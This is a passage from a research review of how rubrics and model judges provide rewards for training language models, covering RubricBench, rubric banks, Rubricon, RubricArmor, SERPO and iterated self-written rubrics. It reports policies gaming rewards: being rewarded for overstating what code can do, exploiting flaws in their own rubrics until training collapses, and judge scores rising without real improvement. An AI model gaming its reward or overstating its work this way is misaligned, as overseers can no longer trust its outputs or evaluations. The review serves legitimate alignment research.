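| None (starting model) | 6.02 | 5.49 |
| One overall rating | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Prompt-specific rubric | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| Error counting | 5.31 | 5.20 |

Training with error counting led to about 0.3 fewer errors per image than training with the rubric, and for garments worn by another person, the rubric did no better than no training. But a single overall rating did almost as well as error counting, and the rubrics were at a disadvantage because a model had to write them without a reference. The evaluation measure also counts errors, which favours a policy trained to reduce them. In a small study with 25 sets of images, the image with the best score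 on this measure was people's favourite 60% of the time, compared with 30% for rubrics. People did not compare images from the trained models.

It's unclear how far this carries over to text. Ikezogwo and colleagues expect errors to be fewer and more structured than acceptable outputs, while Mahmoud and colleagues think an answer can go wrong in too many ways to list. Both can be right about their own subject, because a sleeve of the wrong length is visible in the picture, but a judge can recognise a wrong dose only if it knows the right one. If medical answers were judged by counting errors, the rubric's author would therefore not have to foresee every fault, but the judge would have to know much more. The method would also need some way to penalise omissions, since a short, vague answer contains few errors.

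## Rubrics written by models

Counting errors requires no rubric, but most of the training methods described so far use a separate rubric for each prompt, and models write many of these. Writing a rubric takes a different ability from applying one. For example, a judge might check whether an answer warns against combining two drugs, but the model that writes this criterion has to know that the warning matters before it sees the answer. In most of the earlier tests on fixed answers, the judges received good criteria or correct answers from someone else. When Asgari and colleagues had Claude Opus write the checks, nearly every correct report failed them.

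### Three ways to generate a rubric

A model can write a rubric from the prompt alone. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) give typical instructions for this in *Support Vector Rubrics*. The model identifies the task and its explicit constraints, sketches what a strong answer would cover and how answers are likely to fail, and then writes four to seven criteria. Everything in the rubric comes from the prompt or from what the model already knows.

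The second way is to also give the model a reference answer, as Gunjal and colleagues did. The model can then copy facts that it did not know or would not have thought of.

The third way is to show the model a better and a worse answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *OpenRubrics*, illustrate this with a request to put the sentence "I was delighted to hear from you" into the negative. The better answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the worse one is "I did not hear from you". Both are negative sentences, so a criterion that only repeats the request can't distinguish them. Comparing them suggests a further criterion, that the negation should keep the original meaning. But this method requires knowing first which answer is better. Liu, Xu and colleagues took these judgments from existing preference data and, for science and medicine, from reward models.

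For the blood-pressure question, the three ways might lead to criteria like these:

| What the model sees | Possible criterion |
|---|---|
| The question | Recommends a treatment suitable for a patient with diabetes |
| The question and the doctor's answer | Recommends an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, but not both together |
| The question, a good answer and a bad one that combines the two "for extra protection" | Does not present the combination as safer |

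Only a judge that knows which treatments are suitable can apply the first criterion. A model with enough medical knowledge could write the second criterion from the question alone, but it would have to think of the dangerous combination on its own.

### Measuring the rubric gap

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well models write rubrics from the prompt alone. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets that label one answer in each pair as better. The prompts cover chat, coding, science and maths, instruction following and safety. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged their lists, keeping only what both agreed on. Most of the final rubrics have four to six criteria.

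A judge then picked the better answer in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human rubric. The *rubric gap* is the difference in accuracy between the last two, with the judge held fixed. These are the results in percent for three of the seven judges:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Rubric gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
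| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

Without a rubric, DeepSeek did worse than guessing, probably because Zhang and colleagues had looked for pairs where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident.

The gap was between 22 and 28 points for all seven judges, including much weaker ones. GPT-4o-mini scored 73.4% with human rubrics, while Gemini-3-Pro scored 60.4% with its own. This fits the weak-judge argument, since the weaker judge did better when humans had decided what to check.

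The benefit of a self-written rubric over no rubric is much less certain. When Sun and colleagues repeated the test, GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1% without a rubric and 51.8% with its own. In the original study, it had scored 40.2% without one. GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with its own. The repeated test still found a gap between self-written and human-written rubrics, with GPT-OSS-120B scoring 59.0% with its own and 83.1% with human ones.

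To check whether the rubrics or the judges were at fault, Zhang and colleagues had people apply both kinds of rubric to 100 of the pairs:

| Who applied the rubric | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Switching from human rubrics to Gemini's lowered results by 31 points when people applied them and by 29 when Gemini did. Replacing the people with Gemini lowered results by 9 points with human rubrics and by 7 with Gemini's. On these pairs, changing the source of the rubric had three to four times as much effect as changing who applied it.

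The generated rubrics also differed from the human ones in content. Zhang and colleagues compared five published methods of prompting a model for criteria. The methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched none of the human criteria. The method with the highest recovery rate started from broad criteria that people had written.

Sampling more rubrics or revising them did not help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, and Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy stayed between 58.0% and 58.6% when it revised its rubrics. Adding human criteria did help. With two randomly chosen human criteria per prompt, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4%, far better than with a full generated rubric, and with up to eight it reached 85.3%.

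### Taking the request at face value

One RubricBench prompt asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries into MongoDB's query language, "to handle all the cases". The human annotators considered covering every case unrealistic. Their rubric requires an answer to say so, define which queries it supports, and provide code for those.

The model's rubric treats "all the cases" as a requirement. It also requires a particular software library and programming pattern, neither of which the user mentioned. One answer offers a partial converter and claims that it handles everything. The other says that full conversion isn't feasible and proposes a limited version. The human rubric scores the second answer higher, but the model's rubric reverses that ranking. If the model's rubric were used as a training reward, the policy would get a higher reward for overstating what its code can do.

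Another user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric rewards asking for the rate, while the model-written rubric checks the arithmetic and so favours an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a figure.

The same fault is most damaging on safety prompts. When a user asked for sexualised content about a real person, the model's rubric required the explicit details and penalised a refusal. The judges' accuracy on safety pairs was 25% to 39% with model-written rubrics and 89% to 95% with human-written ones.

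In each case, the model listed ways to fulfil the request without considering whether an answer should fulfil it as worded. A reference answer that declined the request or asked for clarification would have supplied the missing criterion.

### Errors that remain with human rubrics

Even with human rubrics, the best judges levelled off at about 85%. Zhang and colleagues found that judges often correctly identified a failed criterion, then ignored it in the final verdict. In one case, the human rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that the second answer failed this requirement, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

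In another case, the prompt required a screenplay format and a real NFL quarterback. Neither answer named a real NFL quarterback. The judge picked the one that met four of the five criteria, although the rubric treated the quarterback as essential. These mistakes arise when the judge combines its verdicts on separate criteria, so a program that fails any answer missing an essential criterion could prevent some of them.

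Sometimes both answers met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie with a criterion of its own. These cases reflect a gap in the human rubric rather than a judge misapplying it. Judges also had trouble rewarding an answer for declining an impossible task, even when the rubric called for it.

### Is writing the criteria now the bottleneck?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that rubric quality is now the main limit on rubric-based judging. Their controlled comparison supports this for the pairs they tested, but the size of the gap depends partly on how they chose those pairs and defined a good rubric.

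They selected pairs that would be hard to judge, which leaves more room for a human rubric to help. On three general benchmarks without this selection, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a rubric, so no rubric could add more than 13 points. But the judge's own rubrics lowered its average to 78.5%, so poor rubrics are a problem on easier pairs too.

The low overlap with human criteria also makes the generated criteria look worse than they are. Zhang and colleagues call a generated criterion a "hallucination" if it matches no human one, but a criterion the annotators didn't write can still be useful. The matching was also strict, since two criteria had to accept and reject essentially the same answers. In a separate analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 17.9% of model-written criteria and 10.1% of human ones as irrelevant or invented, so most of the unmatched criteria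 were probably relevant to some degree. The generated rubrics seem to fail mainly because they miss the criterion that separates the two answers.

The human rubrics may also have an advantage because people wrote both the rubrics and many of the preference labels. The rubric writers did not see the answers, so they couldn't fit their criteria to the labels, but they may share the labellers' preferences, such as for short answers over thorough ones. A model's rubric that reflected a different but defensible preference would then be less accurate on RubricBench without being a bad rubric. This explanation is less plausible for the SQL and interest-rate cases, where the model's rubric rewards a false claim or an invented number.

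The evidence therefore shows that models are poor at writing criteria that separate better answers from worse ones when given only a difficult prompt. The 25-point gap between model-written and human rubrics doesn't necessarily apply to every model-written rubric.

### Why generated rubrics worked in training

Gunjal and colleagues' policies scored about the same on HealthBench whether physicians wrote the rubrics or a model wrote them from reference answers. The reference answers probably explain most of the difference from RubricBench, where the models saw only the prompt, because turning a good answer into criteria is easier than working out from the prompt alone what a good answer needs.

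A comparison by Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, supports this. They had a trained model write rubrics first from the question alone, then with sample answers and any available expert material added. They used each rubric to rank answers from eight models and measured the ranking's correlation with the one from an expert's rubric, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

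The correlation rose from 0.226 to 0.353 on finance and law questions, where the added material included an expert's reasoning, and from 0.172 to 0.279 on HealthBench, where it included a doctor's answer. It fell from 0.361 to 0.267 on ProfBench's professional questions, which had no expert material, but there were only 28 tasks and the margins of error overlap.

The two tests also penalise omissions differently. In a RubricBench pair, one missing criterion can reverse the verdict. In training, a rubric that misses two of five important points can still reward the other three, and the policy learns from thousands of prompts. HealthBench also rewards completeness, so a list of facts taken from a doctor's answer suits it well. Such a list would be less useful for the savings question, where the right response is to ask for more information.

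### Learning criteria from preferences

A developer can give the rubric writer outside help without having experts write criteria for each prompt. Sun and colleagues used 36,591 preference examples from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people chose between answers. A model compared the preferred and rejected answers and proposed criteria that separate them. The criteria went into a shared bank of about 1,000, from which a small network selects up to six for each new prompt.

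The judge compares the two answers on every selected criterion. Its comparison $z_i$ is positive if the first answer does better on criterion $i$ and negative if the second does. The overall lead of the first answer is

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i w_i z_i,$$

where $\alpha_i$ measures how relevant the criterion is to this prompt and $w_i$ is its general importance. Training adjusts both so that preferred answers win by a clear margin. If two criteria have combined weights $\alpha_i w_i$ of 0.6 and 0.2, and the first answer wins on one and loses on the other by the same amount, the heavier criterion decides the verdict.

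The pairs that the bank still gets wrong, or gets right only narrowly, show where it needs new criteria. Sun and colleagues call these "support pairs", after the support vector machine, a classification method whose boundary depends on the examples closest to it. The model writes new criteria for these pairs, along with plausible but inferior answers to expose further gaps. The process runs for three rounds.

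With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy on RubricBench rose from 59.0% with self-written rubrics to 82.8% with a rubric bank, almost closing the gap to the 83.1% reached with human-written rubrics. The same bank also worked for four other judges, and accuracy averaged 80.6% across all five.

But the bank seems to capture what kind of answer people prefer more than what each task requires. When the researchers gave all the selected criteria equal weight, accuracy dropped to 64.3%, so most of the gain depends on the learned weights. With a single criterion per prompt, accuracy was still 81.5%. Coding and science make up nearly half of RubricBench, yet the bank hardly ever used the criteria sorted under those subjects. RubricBench also took some of its pairs from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping examples, but any taste the labellers share would remain. On the three general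 benchmarks, the bank averaged 87.2%, almost exactly what the judge scored without a rubric.

The bank and the human rubrics were also right on different sets of pairs. Both were right on 69.6% of pairs, close to the 68.8% expected if their mistakes were unrelated, and each was right alone on about 13%. Their equal accuracy therefore doesn't mean that they measure the same thing. When one user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, the bank scored a neat list of suggestions above the revised text because it had no criterion for whether the answer had done the task. On safety, the bank scored 83.8%, compared with 92.5% for the human rubrics.

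Liu and colleagues also use preferences, but they train a model to write a new rubric for each prompt. To build the training data, they have a model write criteria from a better and a worse answer. The model then judges the same pair with those criteria, and the researchers keep the rubric only if the verdict matches the preference label. The collection covers about 35,700 prompts. They use it to train one 8-billion-parameter model to write rubrics from the prompt alone and another to judge with them.

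Together, the trained rubric writer and judge averaged 70.1% on a group of judging benchmarks, compared with 61.7% for the best rival of similar size. The untrained base model scored 57.7% when it wrote its own rubrics and judged with them. Because both the writer and the judge had extra training, these figures don't show how much the rubrics improved. When Tkachenko and colleagues tested the rubric writer separately, its correlation with expert rubrics was only 0.071 on finance and law and 0.119 on HealthBench. Training on general preferences evidently did not teach it the knowledge these fields require.

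### Borrowing from stronger models

Rubricon, the method of Tkachenko and colleagues, needs no preference labels. It assumes that a strong model usually answers better than a weak one, and it measures how often each model's answers pass a criterion. If 80% of the strong model's answers pass and 33% of the weak model's do, the criterion's edge is the difference, 0.47. A clearly negative edge suggests that the criterion rewards the wrong thing.

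GPT-5.1 writes five draft rubrics, and the system keeps the one with the largest average edge. It adds missing criteria from the other drafts and from the prompt. It then generates deliberately weak answers and answers that meet the whole rubric, and a reviewer looks for faults the rubric missed. Finally, the system removes criteria that a weak or evasive answer could meet, or that the weak model passes more often than the strong one.

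After two rounds, the average correlation with expert rubrics across four benchmarks was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best alternative. In the first round, most of the improvement came from searching generated answers for faults and then pruning the criteria. The resulting rankings are still far from the experts'. On RubricBench, Rubricon scored 59.8%, barely above the 59.3% of a coding agent with no restrictions on how it built rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues counted only pairs whose scores differed clearly, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, but they provide no evidence that the gap has closed.

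The researchers also trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on HealthBench prompts. Training with Rubricon's rubrics led to a score 4.5% higher, in relative terms, than training with rubrics from the best alternative method. They did not train with the physicians' rubrics for comparison, so the result doesn't show how close Rubricon's rubrics come to the physicians'.

The method's assumption could also preserve a strong model's habits. If GPT-5.1 gives longer answers than the weak model, a conciseness criterion might have a negative edge, and the system would remove the criterion. Conciseness suffered most in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric training.

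Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, change the question as well as the rubric. They argue that a vague question forces the rubric writer to produce vague criteria. One user asked how much testosterone is safe for men. Without guidance, a model made the question more specific by asking for the limit in a particular 2018 medical guideline. On each of the six resulting criteria, four sampled answers either all passed or all failed, so the rubric could not distinguish between them.

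QUBRIC extracts key points from the answers of several strong models, then builds a scenario around one or two of those points. The testosterone question became a case about an Olympic powerlifter with an unusually high test result. Ten of its 13 criteria separated the answers, including one on ruling out natural causes. QUBRIC writes these criteria by comparing a strong model's answer with one from the policy, so they target what the policy currently lacks. It keeps only questions that the policy passes 20% to 50% of the time.

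A 32-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained this way improved from 71.0 to 76.5 on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard. These are the scores when the researchers changed one part of the method:

| Training | Arena-Hard, hard prompts |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Full method | 76.5 |
| Original questions, with rubrics | 68.6 |
| Rewritten scenarios without key points | 73.6 |
| Rubrics from the strong model's answer alone | 71.1 |
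| No filter for difficulty | 69.7 |

Both the rewritten questions and the comparison with the policy's answers mattered, and training on the original questions made the policy slightly worse. The experiment had no human rubrics, so it can't show whether QUBRIC closes the rubric gap. QUBRIC avoids part of the problem by replacing open questions with ones whose important points the strong models have already identified.

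### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method that relies on neither preference labels nor a stronger model. It uses the difference between foreseeing a fault and recognising one. A model first writes a rubric from the prompt. It then acts as a policy that games the rubric, writing a bad answer that meets every criterion.

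In their example, a rubric about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer can earn full marks while claiming that Paris is in Asia. A separate call to the model confirms that the fault is real and serious, and another revises the rubric to catch it. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. It repeats this for up to seven rounds.

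Yang and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for all these roles and GPT-4.1-mini to apply the finished rubrics. Over nine sets of answer pairs, average accuracy rose from 70.1% with the first rubrics to 77.1%. *Chasing the Tail*, which refines rubrics by comparing strong answers, reached 74.0% in the same test. Accuracy was 71.7% when the model only described possible faults without writing an answer that contained them, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but weren't deliberately bad. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the gain came more from better criteria than from longer lists.

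The researchers also trained three policies on 2,000 everyday prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other generated rubrics. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score rose from 28.9 before training to 30.2 with the first rubrics and 33.6 with the repaired ones.

Their main results don't include RubricBench, so it is unclear whether the attacks would uncover criteria like the one missing from the SQL rubric. The attacker would have to produce an answer that falsely claims to handle every case, and the model checking it would have to mark that claim as a fault. A checking model that treats full conversion as possible would approve the answer and leave the rubric unchanged.

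A rubric's usefulness still depends heavily on the knowledge of the model that writes it. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, Yang and colleagues kept GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and changed only the model that wrote the rubrics. With unrepaired rubrics, the judge's accuracy was 61.5% when GPT-4.1 wrote them and 85.4% when GLM-5.1 did. Attack and repair raised accuracy with GPT-4.1's rubrics only to 64.8%.

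## Whether a policy can improve under a judge no better than itself

GPT-4.1-mini judged far more accurately with rubrics written by GLM-5.1 than with rubrics written by GPT-4.1, so one way to get a better training signal is to have a more capable model write the rubrics. The developer of the most capable model doesn't have that option. Its policy, judge and rubric writer may all be copies of one model, and it isn't obvious that such a model can improve by training on its own judgments.

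### The sceptical argument

The argument that it will soon run out of things to learn goes like this:

1. Training improves a policy only if higher rewards go to the better answers among those the policy actually writes.
2. A judge with the same knowledge as the policy has the same blind spots.
3. An anchor helps such a judge by bringing in information from outside.
4. Any set of anchors contains a limited amount of information.
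5. So the policy stops improving once it has learned what the anchors can teach, unless someone supplies more.

In the Buspar and Zoloft case, for example, the doctor's statement lets a judge catch an error that it would otherwise share with the policy. But once the policy mentions the risk of serotonin syndrome in every answer, it can learn nothing more from that statement, although the reward may still rise because of judging errors.

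### What a judge can add without knowing more

A policy's best answers are better than its average answer, and a judge no better than the policy may be able to pick them out. Suppose a policy recommends blood tests for potassium in 3 out of 10 answers to the blood-pressure question. A judge with the same knowledge will probably recognise the advice as sound, so training can make the policy give it every time. The answers improve even though nobody has told the policy anything new. Researchers call this *eliciting* an ability that the policy already has.

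Elicitation can't bring out what the policy never writes. If a piece of advice appears in 1 out of 100 answers, about 8% of groups of eight answers will contain it. If it appears in 1 out of 10,000, fewer than 0.1% of groups will, so training can rarely reward it.

Checking can also be easier than producing, which weakens the claim about shared blind spots. Suppose a research plan has to meet ten requirements, and the policy has an independent 90% chance of meeting each. Only about 35% of its plans will meet all ten. A judge of the same ability can check the plan against one requirement at a time, so it may find an omission that the policy made while working on something else. This advantage is smaller for facts, since a judge that has learned a falsehood will approve it however carefully it reads.

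A developer can also spend more computation on judging. If a judge's score for an answer is off by a constant bias $b$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean squared error of an average of $k$ scores is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

Averaging more scores from one model reduces its random errors but not its bias. With a bias of 0.1 and noise of 0.3, averaging 25 scores reduces the noise to 0.06 but leaves the bias at 0.1. The same applies to rubrics. Chen and colleagues report a study in which one model's rubrics were consistent with one another, but rubrics from different models differed widely. Agreement among a model's own rubrics is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

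Search engines, databases and experiments bring in facts that neither model knew. The supply is still limited in principle, but there are millions of published papers and more appear every day, so a policy that can use them may not run out for a long time. However, the policy again has to rely on its own judgement to decide which sources to trust and which of their contents matter to the question.

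Chen and colleagues are optimistic about models that write and apply their own criteria, saying that rubrics which evolve with the model become "self-sustaining training mechanisms that require no external supervisory source". Shan and Shao warn that updating rubric and policy together risks "feedback loops, criterion drift, and evaluator dependence".

The systems that Chen and colleagues describe often have an outside source of information. One keeps only the criteria that correlate with correct answers, which requires knowing the correct answers. Another learns from preference data, and a third calls external verifiers to check suspicious claims.

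### How many human labels an equal judge can save

A mathematical result about evaluation gives some idea of how little an equal judge knows about a policy's errors. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers are correct. People grade $n$ answers, and a judge grades a very large number at almost no cost. The human grades reveal how far off the judge tends to be, so the developer can correct for it. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, the number of human grades needed for the same precision falls to

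$$n' = n(1 - \rho^2).$$

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

A simple case shows why. Let the model and the judge each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and let the judge mark an answer correct when it agrees with its own. How much this saves depends on whether the two make the same mistakes:

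| Their mistakes fall on | $\rho^2$ | Human labels that do the work of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 0.375 | 625 |
| Questions unrelated to each other | 0.265 | 735 |
| The same questions | 0 | 1,000 |

Even in the first row, half of the disagreements between judge and model are the judge's mistakes. In the last row, the judge approves every answer, so its verdicts contain no information. If the judge and model were both 90% accurate and never made the same mistake, 556 labels would be enough, and that number approaches 500 as their accuracy approaches 100%. On real data, Dorner and colleagues reduced the number of labels needed by less than the theoretical limit allows.

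Correcting a poor judge's scores also takes more human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a condition that guarantees a corrected estimate is less biased than the raw one. Meeting it takes about 40 times as many human labels for a judge that grades 55% of answers correctly as for one that grades 90% correctly.

These results are about measuring a model, whereas training only requires the judge to rank the answers to each prompt well enough. So a judge may still be useful for training a policy even if it saves few human labels. But the developer also has to find out whether the training worked, and a judge no better than the policy is little help with that.

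### Training without outside answers or criteria

The hardest test of the sceptical argument is a system that receives almost no outside information. *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds one from three copies of the same Qwen model. One copy is the policy, another writes rubrics and the third is the judge. Only the policy changes during training. The system works on test-set prompts without reference answers, official criteria, search results or help from another model.

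For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers and the judge scores them with the current rubric. The system stores a good, a middling and a bad answer, chosen so that their scores are far apart. Periodically, the rubric writer compares the stored answers and proposes criteria that explain the differences. A criterion gets more weight if the judge's scores on it vary and rank the good answers above the bad ones. The system deletes criteria that stay among the weakest for three rounds in a row.

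This procedure is circular, because an answer counts as good only if the same judge gave it a high score. A criterion that contradicted the judge's earlier opinion would lose weight even if it were right.

The method also scores each criterion by comparing the probabilities that the judge gives to "pass" and "fail", rather than recording a yes or no. If "pass" is twice as likely as "fail", the answer scores 0.67 on that criterion. These finer scores separate answers that would otherwise tie. With yes-or-no verdicts, the smaller policy finished about 3 points lower on HealthBench.

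GPT-5.1 graded the open-ended tests with their official rubrics, and it played no part in training. The two multiple-choice tests, MedQA and GPQA-Diamond, need no judge. Separate policies trained on the HealthBench prompts and on those of ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. The policies trained on HealthBench took the other medical tests, and those trained on ResearchQA took the other science tests:

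| Test | Prompts used in training? | Qwen3 4B, before | After | Qwen3.5 9B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | yes | 32.3 | 49.8 | 44.7 | 65.3 |
| ResearchQA | yes | 57.3 | 77.6 | 68.6 | 83.2 |
| LLMEval-Med | no | 59.8 | 62.5 | 69.3 | 74.2 |
| RaR-Science | no | 67.3 | 68.1 | 77.9 | 79.9 |
| MedQA | no | 53.8 | 54.7 | 69.8 | 71.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | no | 53.0 | 59.1 | 70.2 | 72.2 |

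The policy gains between 15 and 21 points on the prompts it practised on, and between 0.8 and 6.1 points on others. So a policy can improve when a copy of itself is the judge, even as measured by an independent evaluator, but much of what it learns is specific to those practice prompts.

The gains seem to come more from eliciting what the policy already knows than from teaching it new knowledge. One comparison method rewards an answer for including the claims that appear in at least half of the policy's answers to that prompt. This raised the 4B model's HealthBench score from 32.3 to 43.7, about two thirds of the full method's gain. The policy was already making those claims, and training got it to make them more consistently. HealthBench rewards complete answers, so it suits elicitation. On MedQA, which tests medical knowledge directly, the full method gained only about 1 point.

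For comparison, Wang and colleagues also trained with a larger Qwen judge that had the official rubrics. The two models then scored 56.1 and 68.4 on HealthBench, 6 and 3 points above the closed system, but the closed system did better on the tests with other prompts. The official criteria apparently helped with the prompts they were written for, but not with medicine or science in general.

Training the judge or the rubric writer along with the policy made the results worse. The smaller policy's HealthBench score dropped from 49.8 to 43.2 when the judge was also trained, and to 43.8 when the rubric writer was. A training loop that can change its own standard may drift towards one that is easier to meet.

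The gains also slowed. The main runs lasted 30 epochs, or passes through the prompts. Wang and colleagues extended one run to 45 epochs, which raised the score by 3.6%, or about 1.8 points. That is about a fifth of the earlier gain per epoch. In another run, they switched to ResearchQA prompts after 30 epochs on HealthBench. Over the next 30 epochs, the ResearchQA score rose from 64.0 to 75.8 and the HealthBench score from 48.5 to 51.4. New questions evidently helped the policy keep improving, even without answers.

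### Criteria from published papers

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, also used a frozen copy of the policy as the judge, but they gave the judge criteria from outside the policy. The task was to write a plan for a research project. Llama 4 Maverick extracted examples from published papers, each with a research goal, criteria for a good plan and a reference solution. Claude 4 Sonnet selected the best example from each paper and cut its rubric to ten criteria. This produced 6,872 training examples from machine learning papers.

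The policy was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. It received only the goal, while the judge, a frozen copy of it, also received the criteria and the reference solution. The judge had to list a plan's weaknesses before grading it. For each criterion, it also checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as whether the plan was specific and worth its cost, and counted the criterion as met only if that part broke none of them. Plans over 750 words lost a full point, which kept the policy from earning credit by writing at length.

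After a single training run, 25 machine-learning experts compared the trained policy's plans for 100 research goals with the original model's. Three experts spent up to 45 minutes on each pair. They preferred the trained policy's plan in 70% of their judgements, and rated its plans 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. All three experts preferred the trained policy's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for two. These experts had no part in the training, so this is good evidence that a policy can become better than its judge.

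The experts, however, considered the trained policy's plan more feasible in only 36% of comparisons and clearer to execute in 44%. During training, the judge's scores for cost and effort had risen, while Claude 4 Sonnet's scores for the same quality had fallen. The judge could not detect that the plans were becoming too complicated, so the training did not discourage the policy from complicating them.

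The judge's scores also became misleading after about 120 steps, when its overall scores kept rising but Claude's no longer rose with them. Goel and colleagues therefore used the policy from step 100. This means a stronger model both chose the criteria and helped decide when to stop. Goel and colleagues point out that human experts would have to do this work for a frontier model, because no stronger model would be available.

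Experiments with a smaller policy, Qwen3 4B, help to show what the papers contributed. Claude 4 Sonnet measured the share of criteria that the policy's plans met:

| Training of the 4B policy | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.0% |
| Imitating the reference solutions | 3.4% |
| 4B judge, full criteria, drift penalty | 21.7% |
| 30B judge, full criteria, drift penalty | 23.3% |
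| 30B judge, full criteria, no drift penalty | 29.7% |
| 30B judge, general guidelines only, no drift penalty | 20.9% |

The small policy gained nearly 10 points with a judge of its own size. Using the 30B judge added less than 2 more points under the same penalty for drifting from the starting model, although that run was longer. In the runs without the penalty, the paper-specific criteria account for about half of the total gain.

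The best policy also met more criteria than the reference solutions, which scored 24.1%. Goel and colleagues describe those solutions as vague summaries that leave out important details. A policy can therefore surpass its reference answers when the judge also has a rubric.

The larger policy's gains carried over between fields. Training on medical goals raised its score by a relative 15% on machine-learning goals and 17.5% on goals from recent preprints. Facts about medicine would not help much with a physics project, so the policy probably learned to be more thorough. Goel and colleagues say the training may elicit abilities the model already had. They ran the loop only once and did not test whether the improved policy could serve as a better judge for another run.

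### A policy that researches its own criteria

In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained a policy with rubrics it wrote itself. In each round, the current policy searches for information about each of 1,000 training questions and writes a rubric from what it finds. Training with those rubrics produces the policy that writes the next set. The information comes from search results, but the policy chooses what to search for and what to turn into criteria. A larger Qwen model had also supplied 1,000 examples of how to use the search tools.

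The table gives my averages of the scores in the paper for an 8-billion-parameter policy, on three tests of research tasks and three exams with fixed answers:

| Source of the rubrics | Research tasks | Exams |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| The policy, round 1 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| The policy, round 2 | 49.0 | 71.4 |
| The policy, round 3 | 49.4 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5, one round | 51.3 | 69.7 |
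| Gemini, one round | 51.1 | 72.0 |

The exams have fixed answers, so their scores don't depend on any judge, and almost all of the gain on them came in the first round. On research tasks, three rounds of self-written rubrics gained 1 point, while one round with rubrics from GPT-5 gained almost 3. The changes in later rounds are also hard to distinguish from chance. When Mei and colleagues changed only the size of the first-round rubrics, the average on research tasks ranged from 45.4 to 50.6.

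The original model was also trained separately on each round's rubrics. With only the third set, it did about as well as the model that had already been through the two earlier rounds, so whatever gain the third round brought came from its rubrics. About 4% of the first-round rubrics contained a numerical threshold, compared with about 40% in the third round. The later rubrics are therefore more specific, but counting thresholds doesn't show whether they are set correctly.

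Mei and colleagues ran a 30-billion-parameter policy for five rounds to find out when the loop breaks down. Its average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and it could no longer learn in the fifth. They explain that the policy learns to exploit flaws in its rubrics and then writes the next rubrics itself, so the distortion grows with each round. Access to search did not prevent this.

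They propose a warning sign, the share of answers that score either 0 or at least 0.99. If this share is $P_n$ in round $n$, training should stop when

$$P_n > \max(0.15,\ 2P_{n-1}).$$

In the 30B run, the share was 0.096 in the first round, 0.054 in the second and 0.195 in the third. The rule would have stopped the run one round before the collapse. A run with a 14B policy showed the same pattern, but two runs are too few to show how often the rule would miss a collapse or stop a healthy run.

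### People who correct the judge

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, supplied new information between rounds. Their system, VeriFine, trains a policy that takes video from a car, explains what the car should do and plans a path. A judge scores the explanation against a rubric covering safety, attention to the relevant objects and sound reasoning about cause and effect. The judge has only 2 billion parameters to the policy's 8 billion, but it learned to judge from Claude Opus 5.

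When progress stalls, or when the judge's scores rise without real improvement, the system selects cases the judge has difficulty scoring and sends them to people to score. An AI agent revises the rubric until the judge's scores agree more closely with theirs. The agent then returns the remaining disagreements to the people, who sometimes change their own scores. The revised judge helps choose the next training examples and supplies the reward.

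This outside help greatly improved the judge's agreement with people on difficult scenes. The first-round judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.72 on mostly ordinary scenes, but at only 0.07 on the difficult scenes that became important later. After people helped revise the rubric, the second judge reached 0.74 on those difficult scenes. The revised rubric also raised Claude Opus 5's correlation from 0.67 to 0.85, so even a frontier model needed people's corrections.

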